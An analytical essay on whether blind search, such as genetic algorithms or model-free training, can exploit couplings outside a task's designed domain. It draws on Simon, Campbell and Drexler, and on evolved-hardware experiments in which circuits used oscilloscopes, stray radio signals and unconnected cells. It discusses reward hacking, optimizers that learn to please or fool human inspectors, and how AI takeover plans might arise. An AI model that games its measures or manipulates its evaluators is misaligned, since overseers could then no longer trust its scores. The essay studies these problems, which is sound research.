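# Whether Exploiting Links Between Domains Requires Modeling Them or Can Arise from Blind Search

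## Domains, couplings and blind search

Engineers build machine-learning systems for particular tasks, such as playing chess, designing a circuit or drawing maps from aerial photographs. Each system runs on physical hardware, and events outside the task can affect its score. Researchers disagree about whether a system can exploit such outside links without having a model of them. Some argue that it cannot, because training on a narrow task gives a system no knowledge of the rest of the world, and acquiring that knowledge would take a lot of resources without improving its score. Others point to evolved circuits, game-playing programs and neural networks that used links nobody had modeled. Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by "outside", "search" and "model".

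A task's *domain* is the set of variables and rules that its designer treats as relevant. For a chess program, these are the board, the pieces, the rules and perhaps the clock. The domain is part of the designer's description, and variables outside it can still affect the program's performance. The processor heats up as the program calculates, and a hot processor runs more slowly, so the temperature of the room has some effect on the quality of the moves. The result of each game is stored in a file, so anything that alters the file alters the score. A causal dependency of this kind, between a variable inside the domain and one outside it, is a *coupling*. *Boundary-crossing* means improving performance on a task by using a coupling that the designer left out. A chess program would be boundary-crossing if it scored better because its output had corrupted the results file, but not if it scored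 better by calculating more deeply.

### Why designers leave things out

A model can usually leave out most of the world without harm. The standard explanation comes from *The Architecture of Complexity*, by the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962), which describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Each cubicle starts at a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

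Let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. This coefficient is zero for cubicles with no common wall, large for neighbors in the same room, and small for neighbors on opposite sides of a room wall. In a table of the coefficients that lists the cubicles room by room, the large values form square blocks along the diagonal, and every value outside the blocks is below some small bound ε. Simon calls a system with such a table *nearly decomposable*, meaning that its parts interact strongly within themselves and weakly with one another. Each part therefore behaves almost independently over short periods, and over long periods the parts affect one another only in the aggregate. Once a room has settled, a single temperature describes it, and its effect on neighboring rooms can be calculated without the temperatures of its individual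 cubicles.

An invented example shows how much the two time scales can differ. Suppose two cubicles of unit heat capacity exchange heat only with each other, so the temperature difference between them shrinks in proportion to e^(−2rt). Let r be 1 per hour for a thin partition and 0.01 per hour for a room wall, and let the cubicles start 10 degrees apart. After three hours, the difference is about 0.02 degrees across a partition and 9.4 degrees across a room wall. Across the room wall, it takes almost ten days to fall below a tenth of a degree. Someone predicting the temperatures in one room over the next three hours can therefore ignore the rest of the building.

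Simon generalizes this into the "empty world hypothesis" that most things are only weakly connected to most other things, so a tolerable description needs only a tiny fraction of all possible interactions. Someone studying relations between two nations does not trace every citizen's dealings with every citizen of the other nation. A designer who likewise ignores weak connections saves memory and calculation, and normally loses very little accuracy.

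Simon himself acknowledges several limits to near-decomposability. Very few conceivable systems have the property, though he believes it is common in nature, and the number that qualify depends on how small ε must be. In an economy, household consumption is strongly linked to most of the other parts, so the division into blocks has to be modified to include it. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog essay on social theory, goes further and argues that his account is significantly incomplete compared with newer work on complex adaptive systems. Simon also leaves open whether people understand the world because its parts are loosely connected, or whether it only looks that way because they miss the rest. This matters to designers because a description omits any interaction that nobody has noticed, whether it is weak or strong.

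The coefficients in Simon's building never change, but many real couplings are intermittent, and their average strength can be misleading. Suppose a heavy door between two of the rooms is open for one hour in a thousand. It passes no heat when shut and has an r of 5 per hour when open. Its average coefficient is 0.005, half that of the room wall, so it would look negligible in a table of averages. Yet during the hour it is open, a 10-degree difference between the rooms falls to less than a thousandth of a degree.

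Two couplings may thus have similar averages but differ in most other ways. The effect of room temperature on the chess program is weak and always present, so every game contains a trace of it among much noise. A software fault that overwrites the results file whenever the program prints a certain rare character is strong but seldom triggered. Thousands of games may pass without triggering it before one game changes the whole record. Simon comes close to describing this second kind when he remarks that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong and very specific interactions between distant things, but he does not consider what happens if the strong link is usually idle. An average over past games also does not establish how often the fault will occur in future ones, since that depends on what the program prints.

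### Blind search

The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the phrase "blind variation and selective retention" in a 1960 paper on creative thought. An essay published after his death in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997) rearranges the core of that paper. Campbell wanted to explain how living things, from some virus-like ancestor to the modern physicist, had gained knowledge of their surroundings. He argued that wise anticipation only draws on knowledge already held, so real gains must come from explorations that go beyond foresight. The explorations that succeed are originally as blind as those that fail, and the environment determines which succeed. This process needs a source of variation, consistent selection, and a way to preserve and reproduce the selected variants.

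The word "blind" has caused confusion ever since. Simonton (2022) writes in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that Campbell gave examples and a few criteria instead of a precise definition, and never required the variants to be random. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, distinguishes several meanings that readers had confused. Variation is random if all variants are equally likely. It is undirected, in the biologists' sense, if a variant's usefulness doesn't affect its chance of arising. Ultraviolet light can raise the mutation rate at some places in a genome, but the mutations there are still undirected. Variation is unjustified if nobody knows in advance whether the variant is worthwhile, which is the meaning Campbell later preferred. Simonton treats blindness as a matter of degree, so an idea is blinder the less its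 creator knows beforehand about its usefulness.

Because this report's question is about models, *blind search* here means generating variants and keeping those that score well, without predicting why they score well. This is broader than the biologists' sense, because past scores may steer the next variants. But it excludes some guesses that "unjustified" would include, such as a physicist's guess from a theory, because the theory gives a reason why the guess should work.

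Scores can guide a search effectively without any such reason. Simon describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A thief who tries whole combinations will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the thief will need to try only about five hundred settings on average. The thief has to know that a click means progress, but doesn't need to know how the lock works.

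Modern training methods fit the definition to different degrees. A *genetic algorithm* fits it best. The program keeps a population of candidate designs, coded as strings of symbols, and scores each one. It copies the better candidates, splices pieces of them together, changes a few symbols at random and scores the new population. The score affects only which strings get copied, not the random changes. *Universal Selection Theory* (Cziko, 1995) explains that this is enough to make the search cumulative, since each generation consists of variations on the best of the previous one.

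In *reinforcement learning* an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes model-based methods, which use a predictive model of the environment to compare candidate actions in simulated runs, from model-free ones. A model-free method learns from experience either a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, or a value function, which estimates the reward to come. Q-learning, a well-known model-free method, keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. After every step it moves that number some way toward

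r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that followed, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount factor between zero and one. The rule keeps no record of how the action led to the new situation, or of what produced the reward. One might object that Q(s, a) is itself a prediction, and on Simonton's scale the agent does become less blind as its estimates improve. But Q(s, a) is a prediction of how much reward will come. It includes nothing about why, so model-free learning counts as blind search on the definition above.

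The fit is loosest for networks that learn by gradients. A neural network's output depends on a very large number of adjustable weights. The *gradient* of the score is a list of slopes, one per weight, each showing how fast the score would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Training moves all the weights a small step along their slopes, computes new slopes and repeats. In the adversarial version, two networks supply each other's scores. A generator produces images, for example, and a discriminator classifies each image as real or generated. Training adjusts the generator's weights to increase the discriminator's errors and the discriminator's weights to reduce them.

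Gradient training has no population of competing variants, and Campbell's variation and selection are hard to find in it. Cziko classes backpropagation, the usual procedure for computing the slopes, as instruction rather than selection. He compares it to climbing a hill, where the climber may get stuck on a minor peak. Escaping it means starting again from new random weights, which brings back blind variation. Gradient training is directed, but a slope shows only how the score changes near the current weights and gives no account of causes. If a faint pattern in the corner of an image sways the discriminator, the gradient will include a push toward that pattern, whether it reflects something in the photographed scene or an accident of the discriminator's own weights. Backpropagation works through the exact formula of both networks, which is a kind of description, but only of the networks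 themselves.

### The searcher and its product

Whether a search uses a model is a separate question from whether the thing it produces has one, though writers on the subject often merge the two. The answer to the second question also depends on the kind of model. An *explicit model* is a stored description of how actions lead to outcomes, which a system consults when it chooses, as a chess program consults the rules of chess when it looks ahead. An *implicit model* is information about the environment that an observer can recover from a system's behavior or internal states, whether or not the system consults it. Zhu notes that the term "world model" has become loose enough to cover even policies, on the ground that effective action often requires some implicit grasp of how the environment works.

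Campbell gives a good example of how information can get into a product without anyone putting it there. Sharks and killer whales are not close relatives, but they have similar shapes, muscles and fins, partly because hydrodynamics helped to select both. An engineer could learn something about water from the way a shark swims, even though neither the shark nor natural selection used equations.

A search process and its product can also differ in whether they have a model. Natural selection has no explicit model of anything, yet it produced human beings, who plan. An engineer who understands heat flow, on the other hand, may design a thermostat that consists of a bent metal strip and a switch. Campbell's theory covers the first case. On his account, vision, learning and thought are shortcuts that let an organism find out what fails without dying, and the wisdom in them came originally from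 blind variation and selection. *Variations in Variation and Selection* (Bickhard and Campbell, 2003) argues that any guidance a process has in advance is either luck or the product of earlier selection. This claim is about the origin of the guidance and does not imply that a planner's present search is blind. Cziko allows that a mechanism with a selectionist origin may now work in some other way.

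Campbell came to think the distinction also mattered for what counts as "knowledge". In 1960 he had counted any stored program for adapting to the environment as knowledge, including bodily form. By 1995 he reserved the word for the shortcuts, which included a shark's vision but not its streamlined body. Theorems about when a successful system must contain a model likewise apply to the finished system, and do not establish how the search that produced it worked.

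Training is a search, and a finished system may search again every time it acts. In model predictive control, which Zhu describes, the controller uses an explicit model to plan a short way ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again from wherever it has ended up. An agent may instead train on simulated experience that a model generates and then act without the simulator, through a policy that maps situations directly to actions. Such an agent uses an explicit model during training but not afterwards. The reverse is true of human planners, who use an explicit model but were produced by natural selection, which did not. The claim that a chess program corrupted its results file "without a model" is therefore ambiguous, because it could be about the training or the trained program, and could rule out only an explicit model or an implicit one as well.

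## The argument that crossing a boundary needs a costly world model

People who doubt that narrow systems can cross boundaries seldom set out their reasons in order, because they are usually arguing about something larger, such as whether advanced AI will be safe. At its strongest, their case has four steps:

1. To exploit a coupling, a system must represent both sides of it.
2. That representation costs data and capacity.
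3. Narrow training does not repay the cost, so it does not produce the representation.
4. A narrowly trained system therefore stays inside its domain.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "represent" means the same thing throughout.

### A chip-layout optimizer

A hypothetical company trains a program to arrange the blocks of a computer chip. The program proposes layouts, a simulator rejects any that would overheat or fail to work, and three engineers look at the rest on a screen and mark them out of ten. Training adjusts the program to raise its average mark. The company's domain consists of the blocks, the wires between them, the heat and the signal delays. The company treats the marks as a measurement of the chip.

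But the marks also depend on the engineers. Suppose they prefer a layout with its blocks in straight rows to a faster one that looks messy. The positions of the blocks are then coupled to the engineers' taste, which is outside the domain and affects the marks. If the program came to earn higher marks by straightening its rows even though this made its layouts slower, it would be boundary-crossing.

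The four steps give reasons to expect otherwise. To exploit the engineers' taste, the program would have to connect rows of blocks with what people like to look at. Its lists of components and coordinates contain nothing about people or screens, so it would need more data and would have to use some of its weights to store what it learned. Those weights would then be unavailable for information about wires, which is far more useful for designing chips. Training should therefore lead the program to store information about chips, and it should please the engineers only by producing good chips.

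The argument is more persuasive when the crossing is more ambitious. Suppose the program could secure perfect marks forever by arranging the blocks to spell out a message that persuaded an engineer to change the marking software. It would need language and some model of what engineers can do and what might persuade them. Half a message would not raise its marks, so the program could not use them to tell whether it was getting closer. It is hard to see how a program that modeled only chips would find such a message.

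### Drexler's case for task focus

Drexler (2019) gives the fullest defense of these premises in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argues that advanced AI can consist of many services with bounded tasks, including the task of developing new services, rather than a single agent with its own goals. *Book Review* (2019), a blog essay on the report, gives an example: Google Translate and the Go-playing program AlphaGo are separate systems, and nobody has a reason to write one program that does both jobs.

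Drexler expects services to keep to their tasks mainly for an economic reason: "Because off-task capabilities are costly, they will be excluded by cost-sensitive optimization." A race car, for example, cannot carry a load of passengers. Drexler thinks that stronger optimization for a bounded task tightens the constraints on a system's behavior, contrary to what many people assume, because it removes whatever the task does not need. He writes that components built this way "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination." These passages support the second and third premises, that knowledge of the outside world is costly and that training for a bounded task will leave it out.

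Drexler comes closest to the first premise in remarking that "tasks that require absent information cannot be performed." Information missing from a system's inputs, in both training and use, will also be missing from its outputs unless the system can infer it. Inference has limits, since nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. The remark still falls short of the first premise because it covers only tasks that require the missing information, and it leaves open whether exploiting a coupling is such a task.

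Drexler also attaches conditions to the conclusion: optimization tends to reduce risk when the objective is bounded in space, time and scope, and when the score penalizes both resource use and off-task effects. A company can penalize an effect only if it can detect it, which is doubtful for the engineers' taste. Drexler accepts that a service might perform unknown tasks, but not ones that are "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives." This leaves a large gap, because boundary-crossing improves the score by definition. It is therefore relevant as far as training is concerned, and only its cost could rule it out.

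The comparison with vehicles has a similar gap. A race car has no passenger seats because seats add weight. But every race car disturbs the air behind it without needing an extra part. A team that kept whichever designs won races might keep one that won by slowing the cars behind it, even if nobody on the team had thought about air.

Drexler has kept the main position in newer writing. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective in Drexler's newsletter *AI Prospects*, maintains that structured workflows can steer superintelligent-level capabilities "without autonomous agents pursuing their own agendas." Drexler also makes room for general systems, writing in the subtitle of a June 2025 essay in the newsletter that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role."

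That remark fits a distinction already in the 2019 report, between limiting a system's task and limiting its knowledge. A translation program only turns one string of text into another, but it would need to know about sports, human motives and technical subjects to do this as well as a good human translator. Drexler expects strong incentives to add such knowledge, and considers it compatible with a stable, well-bounded task. This is a problem for the third premise, because a broad model can sometimes be worth building for a narrow task. The premise is most plausible for systems that developers train separately for each task, using only data about that task. It is much less plausible for systems such as language models, which learn general skills from broad data and then apply them to new tasks, because they already have knowledge of the world from their earlier training.

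### What "represent" has to mean

Even for a program trained only on chips, the resources a representation needs depend on how much it has to contain. Suppose the company discourages large programs by deducting one mark for every million weights. A detailed model of the engineers' habits and moods takes two million weights and would raise the average mark by 0.5. The deduction is two marks, so training that optimizes the total will not keep the model. A simple tendency to put blocks in straight rows takes ten weights and raises the average by 0.3. The deduction is a hundred-thousandth of a mark, so training will keep the tendency if the search finds it.

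Finding it may not be difficult. Early in training, some layouts happen to have straighter rows than others and get slightly better marks. Training strengthens whatever produced those layouts. No step refers to the engineers, and the finished program contains no description of them.

If "represent" means having an explicit model, the first premise is false in this example, because the program exploits the engineers' taste without one. A defender might reply that the tendency toward straight rows is itself a representation. It is one in the implicit sense, since an observer could learn something about the engineers by studying the layouts. But this representation takes ten weights, so the third premise fails, because the benefit in training for chips easily justifies them. The premises are therefore not all true under either meaning.

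The figures are invented, so they show that the argument can fail but not how often it does. The argument still seems sound for the message to the engineer. Any arrangement of blocks that worked would have to contain a good deal of information about language and people, whether or not the program could consult it, so it would require a lot of resources under either meaning of "model". The argument is therefore strongest for couplings that nobody could exploit with a simple habit.

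### Unintended solutions without an agent

The classic reply to the argument grew out of a debate about "tool AI", meaning software that works out an answer and leaves people to act on it, as a route planner does. When nobody knows how to solve a problem, programmers cannot write out the solution step by step, so they write a test for success and run a search for something that passes. The test does not separate the solutions they had in mind from others that also pass, and a more powerful search finds more of both kinds. The result may therefore be something nobody intended, even though the search has no goals in the world and takes no action there. Many people find tool AI reassuring because it lacks such goals, but if the result is a design, people may act on it by building it.

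Drexler knows this line of thought, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the related danger that a question-answering system might recruit people as its unwitting tools. Drexler also describes the worry that powerful optimization of a badly defined goal will produce "perverse plans" that work through unexpected mechanisms. Drexler again answers that planning uses resources, so a system optimized to do little off-task planning has less scope to form such plans. This is a good answer when the system has to think up the unintended solution, but it does not cover the straight rows, which nobody planned.

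Aguirre (2023) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that, with current methods, AI systems given a clear measure of success can usually learn to achieve it without anyone explaining how, and that for this reason "we cannot reliably determine what actions they will take". A designer therefore cannot point to what a system was supposed to learn as proof that it will stay in its domain, although unpredictability alone does not establish that it will leave.

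Those who argue that blind search can cross a boundary between domains generally accept that it can't find elaborate plans. A plan for taking over the world, for example, might include inventing a new weapon or running an extraordinarily effective propaganda campaign. The number of possible plans grows explosively with the number of steps, so trying them one after another is hopeless. A machine that found such a plan would probably need a picture of the world about as rich as a human adult's. Both sides therefore agree that elaborate crossings need a model, and they disagree only about simple ones.

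### When people do the selecting

A system whose designs are judged by people is a hard case for the argument, because people's reactions help determine which designs are selected. Kumar and Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers, imagine an advanced system that plans the mass transit network of a new city. Before trusting it, people run it on made-up cities and inspect the results. If the system has no model of humans, a plan that looks good is fairly strong evidence that it is good. If it does, the plan may look good partly because the system can predict what people approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers instead of the material, which makes a high score less informative.

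Kumar and Garrabrant support the view that models matter when they write that manipulation and concealment are "much easier with access to a good psychological model of humans". But they also describe how the problem can arise without such a model. Inspectors who notice a flawed plan reject it and alter the system that produced it, but they leave the system unchanged when they miss the flaw. Over many rounds, this process favors outputs that fool the inspectors. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this "outer-loop" pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that models people, and so less worrying.

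The outer loop could still affect the chip company's program even if the company stopped using the engineers' marks in training. In the arrangement Drexler recommends for design work, the core of the system generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores the results against a specification. People discuss what they want beforehand, designs are screened afterward, and developers upgrade the components based on experience. If the company scraps every version of its program whose layouts the engineers find ugly, their taste will still shape the program, though more slowly.

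The outer loop also weakens the claim that the program has no information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever designed them. Each mark the engineers give also contains a little information about them. By Drexler's own rule, the program's outputs can reflect that information because it was present in training.

Drexler does propose a way to reduce the incentive when an optimizer gives advice. Suppose a fast layout is worth 10 to the company if the engineers approve it, and a tidy one is worth 8. The engineers approve half of the fast layouts and nine in ten of the tidy ones, and a rejected layout is worth nothing. An optimizer that aims at results will compare 0.5 × 10 = 5 with 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and choose the tidy layout. One that aims at the value of a layout *given that the engineers approve it* will compare 10 with 8 and choose the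 fast one. Because the second calculation leaves out the chance of approval, the optimizer gains nothing by influencing it.

This works only if the company can measure a layout's value without asking the engineers. If their marks are the only measure, tidiness inflates that too, and the tidy layout may win again. Drexler also does not expect good scoring to prevail everywhere. Where developers compete and succeed according to demand for their systems' output, advice that maximizes appeal will often be harmful, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false.

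### A strong form and a weak form

The conclusion that a narrow system "stays inside its domain" could mean that the system never crosses the boundary without a model of what lies outside (the strong form), or that without one it crosses less often and more shallowly (the weak form). A crossing is shallow if few things outside the domain have to go right before the score improves. Straight rows are a shallow crossing because they only need an engineer to like them, while the message needs an engineer to read it, believe it, have access to the marking software and change it in the right way.

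Kumar and Garrabrant hold something like the weak form, at least about manipulation. Drexler's conditions also point to the weak form, although some of the wording is more absolute. Drexler says that competencies far from a system's task, such as theorem-proving in a vision system, will be "reliably absent". But a competence is more than a lucky habit, so a vision system could still benefit from some accident of its test images without being able to prove anything. None of these writers asserts the strong form in full.

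One good case would refute the strong form of the argument, and the evolved circuits that used physics outside their design are obvious candidates. The designer must have left the coupling out, and the better score must depend on it. The chip company could test that dependence by hiding the drawings and showing the engineers only the simulated speed and heat of each layout. If straight rows no longer scored better, their advantage had come from how the drawings looked to the engineers.

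Investigators would also have to show that the system had no model of the other domain, which is harder. In one method Drexler describes, they would train a second network to extract a given kind of information from the system's internal states. If the second network fails, the information is probably not there. If it succeeds, defenders of the strong form can point to an implicit model, but they have to explain why narrow training produced one despite the resources it requires.

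Testing the weak form requires a comparison, because it is a claim about frequency and depth that a single case cannot refute. The company could train two versions of its program with the same engineers and the same number of layouts, give only one version a model of the engineers, and record how often each version exploited them and how many steps the exploitation took. If the version without the model exploited the engineers as often and as deeply, the weak form would be wrong for that task. Blind search tries many odd layouts that no reasoning would suggest, so it might find more of the shallow couplings while the version with the model found all the deep ones, in which case the weak form would be half wrong. Anecdotes are little help because people write up the runs in which a program did something strange and seldom count the runs in which it did not.

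## Evolved circuits that used physics outside their design

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex ran experiments that bear directly on the first premise, that a system must represent both sides of a coupling to exploit it. They used genetic algorithms to design electronic circuits, and scored each candidate by building it in hardware and measuring its output. Testing in hardware exposed each circuit to all the physics of its materials and surroundings, including effects the designer had left out, whereas a simulator would have included only the physics its programmers had put in.

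### A circuit that distinguishes two tones

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by writing new bits into its memory. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 grid of cells. Each cell connects to its four neighbors and computes a simple logical function, such as "output 1 only if both inputs are 1". Eighteen bits set each cell's function and connections, so a string of 1,800 bits specified a whole circuit. None of the roughly 10^542 possible strings could damage the chip, so the genetic algorithm could try any of them.

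The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts during one and at 0 volts during the other. A clock or a capacitor would make this easy, since either can time the input, but Thompson provided neither. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, and a cycle of the tones takes about a hundred thousand times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

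The search began with 50 random strings. In each generation the program kept the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents that it chose by rank, often splicing two together and flipping 2.7 bits per string on average. To score a string, it loaded the circuit onto the chip and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. A measuring device added up the output voltage over each tone. If i_t is the reading for tone t, the score was

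(1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of i_t over the 1 kHz tones) − k₂ × (sum of i_t over the 10 kHz tones) |.

Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit merely copying its input to its output would score zero. When both constants were 1, small measurement effects gave these circuits an advantage, and the search could not progress beyond them.

The formula rewards any difference in average voltage, however small. An output that averaged 4.0 volts during one tone and 3.8 volts during the other would score slightly above zero. Experiments that used an earlier measure failed. That measure registered only whether the voltage was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, so it would have treated the two voltages as identical.

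The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit was roughly copying its input. By generation 650, the output stayed high for the 1 kHz tone, with occasional dips, but still followed the 10 kHz tone. Thompson writes that some of the later waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 2,800, the outputs had reversed, to low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz. This didn't affect the score, because the formula ignores the sign. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson continued the search to generation 5,000 and saw no further change.

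Fifty circuits in each of 5,000 generations makes 250,000 evaluations, which take about two weeks at five seconds each. Thompson says the whole experiment took two to three weeks, including time to save data for later analysis, during which he worked on another project. The search accumulated no knowledge of electronics, since it produced each generation using only the previous generation's fifty strings and their scores.

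### Cells that mattered without a connection

To find out which cells the final circuit needed, Thompson wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at a constant value and measured the score again. If the score did not fall, the program left that cell fixed and went on to another. For some cells the effect was too small for the program to detect, and Thompson had to watch the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. The working circuit turned out to use only 32 cells. (Popular retellings often give 37.)

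Some of the cells that mattered had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of these in the top-left corner caused stray pulses or a short delay. Fixing one in the bottom-right corner severely degraded the circuit, even though the output of that cell's logic function wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suggests that these cells may have influenced their neighbors through the shared power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. Bird and Layzell (2002) suggest in *The Evolved Radio* that the circuit may have measured time using stray capacitance, the tendency of parts of a chip to store a little charge.

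Engineers normally try to prevent such effects. Thompson explains that designing a circuit on paper with all of its physics would require equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. Engineers therefore divide the circuit into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat the process at higher levels. This deliberately gives electronics the near-decomposability that Simon found in nature. A logic gate is a group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output is nearly always fully on or fully off. In most designs, a clock gives the gates time to settle before other parts of the circuit read their outputs. Thompson's circuit had no clock and many feedback loops, so its gates acted as amplifiers with continuously varying voltages, and the logical description of the chip no longer predicted its behavior.

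Whether the circuit crossed a domain boundary depends on who defines the domain. The chip's makers treat the cells as logic gates, so to them an unconnected cell is irrelevant. Thompson wanted the search to be able to use any property of the silicon, so it is harder to argue that he had left the physics out. But he had not specified this effect, and his first simplified diagram of the circuit omitted the unconnected cells because nothing linked them to the output.

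### An oscilloscope, a radio and a soldering iron

*The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes a circuit board built for experiments of this kind. Its roughly 1,500 electronic switches, arranged in a triangular grid, connect transistors or other components that the experimenter plugs in. Experimenters can take measurements at every point in the circuit, which they can't do inside a chip.

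One of the first tasks was to evolve a NOT gate, whose output is high when its input is low and vice versa. Layzell gave the search two transistors and a small part of the grid, which allowed about 10^77 circuits. For some 2,000 generations, or up to 100,000 attempts, no circuit scored consistently above zero. Fifty generations after one first did, the search had produced a nearly perfect gate. Yet this gate had no connection to the board's zero-volt line, so it should not have worked. The current was reaching zero volts through the oscilloscope that Layzell had attached to watch the output, and the gate stopped working when the oscilloscope was unplugged.

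A later experiment used ten transistors to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating voltage, with a target frequency of 25 kHz. Conventional oscillators rely on a capacitor for their timing, and Layzell supplied none. Randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation gave the search nothing to build on. Layzell therefore rewarded any output, even noise. The computer took 20 readings over two milliseconds. If a is the average amplitude and f the average frequency, the score for frequencies above 60 Hz was

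a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among the readings and k is a scaling constant. At 60 Hz or below, the score was just a. The ratio rewards steadiness. For instance, if the readings ranged from 20 to 25 kHz and averaged 22.5 kHz, the frequency part of the score would be 0.8 × 22.5 = 18, out of a possible 25 (in units of k).

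Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored well, but the oscilloscope showed signals of only 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and that the signals happened to be steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an antenna. They led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms, which provided the very high impedance a receiver needs to pick up such faint signals.

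The evidence for the radio is less direct than the evidence for the oscilloscope. Bird and Layzell confirmed the high impedance by noticing that, in many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone's hand came near. This shows that the circuits were sensitive to their surroundings, but not where the signals came from. They write that "it seems" some circuits had amplified radio signals, which is a plausible inference, but they report no trial with the computers switched off.

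The unplanned physics in Thompson's chip helped it do its intended task of distinguishing the tones. The radio circuits, however, scored well without becoming oscillators. This is an example of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well through a flaw in the measure or the environment instead of doing the intended task.

Mains electricity in Britain alternates at 50 Hz, and the experimenters chose the 60 Hz cutoff so that a circuit could not earn points for frequency by picking up the mains hum. They had blocked one coupling between the circuit and the laboratory's electrical environment but overlooked another of the same general kind.

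Some of the evolved oscillators depended on the order in which the computer set their switches while loading them. They stopped working when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench from the mains, but they worked again once the computer had reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off. They failed if the computer set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suspect that the circuits needed an initial condition, such as a stored charge, that only the original order produced. Disconnecting the iron would then have disturbed that condition through the power supply.

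### What a simulation leaves out

Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible for a simulation to produce a new kind of sensor like the radio. The programmer has to specify how each feature of the environment affects each part of the circuit, and includes only the features that seem relevant, to keep the calculation manageable. A search inside the simulation can combine these interactions in new ways but cannot add new ones. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behavior in AI systems, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the radio was possible only because the circuits evolved in a physical medium.

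An evolved circuit can be surprising without using anything outside its domain. Layzell describes an earlier experiment in which Thompson evolved an oscillator on a simulated chip. The gates had delays of about a nanosecond, yet the circuit oscillated at only 4 kHz. It produced two fast oscillations of nearly the same frequency, and the small difference between them created a slow beat, as two slightly mistuned strings do. Few engineers would have designed it that way, but every part of it followed the simulator's rules.

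Building a circuit in hardware is not always enough either. Bird, Layzell and colleagues point out in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* that a design made of parts with fixed functions faces the same constraints in the real world as in a simulation. The radio required parts that could take on other roles, such as circuit-board tracks able to act as an antenna.

They know of only one earlier device that formed new sensors in a similar way. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask put electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulfate solution, where electric currents made threads of iron grow. A person rewarded useful behavior by supplying more current, without specifying the threads' shape. In about half a day, Pask trained one of these systems to distinguish a 50 Hz sound from a 100 Hz one. Another became sensitive to magnetism, and another to acidity.

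The claim about simulation is right about couplings that nobody has noticed, but it may still be possible to simulate them once they are noticed. Bird and Layzell simulated the ten successful oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected to find, but the simulated versions did not oscillate, so the two had evidently left something out. The NOT gate did work in simulation once the model included a resistance to represent the oscilloscope. A programmer who had thought of radio waves could have included those too. Simulators also have unnoticed couplings in their own software.

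### Fragile circuits

A common objection is that these circuits were too fragile to matter much. Thompson's chip was at about 31 °C during the evolutionary run, give or take 5 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. He then warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. Each time, the output for one of the two tones became unsteady. This would be expected in a circuit with no clock, because it can measure time only by the behavior of its components, which changes with temperature.

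Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score there, but another of the 50 circuits came within 0.1% of a perfect score. Further evolution restored perfect performance within 100 generations. At the original pace, 100 generations would take about seven hours.

Later accounts often make the circuit sound more fragile than this. Layzell writes that it "failed to work" in another area of the chip, though he adds that it recovered after relatively few generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a well-known collection of similar stories, describes the circuit as working only at the temperatures in the laboratory and exploiting manufacturing peculiarities of one particular chip. Both accounts have some basis, since an engineer who needs a perfectly steady output can consider even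 a small loss a failure. But neither mentions that the best circuit kept about 93% of its score after the move.

Other evolved circuits have been less robust. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on a modern chip and then loaded it onto three others of the same model. It produced no output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero, but the circuit recovered when the chip cooled.

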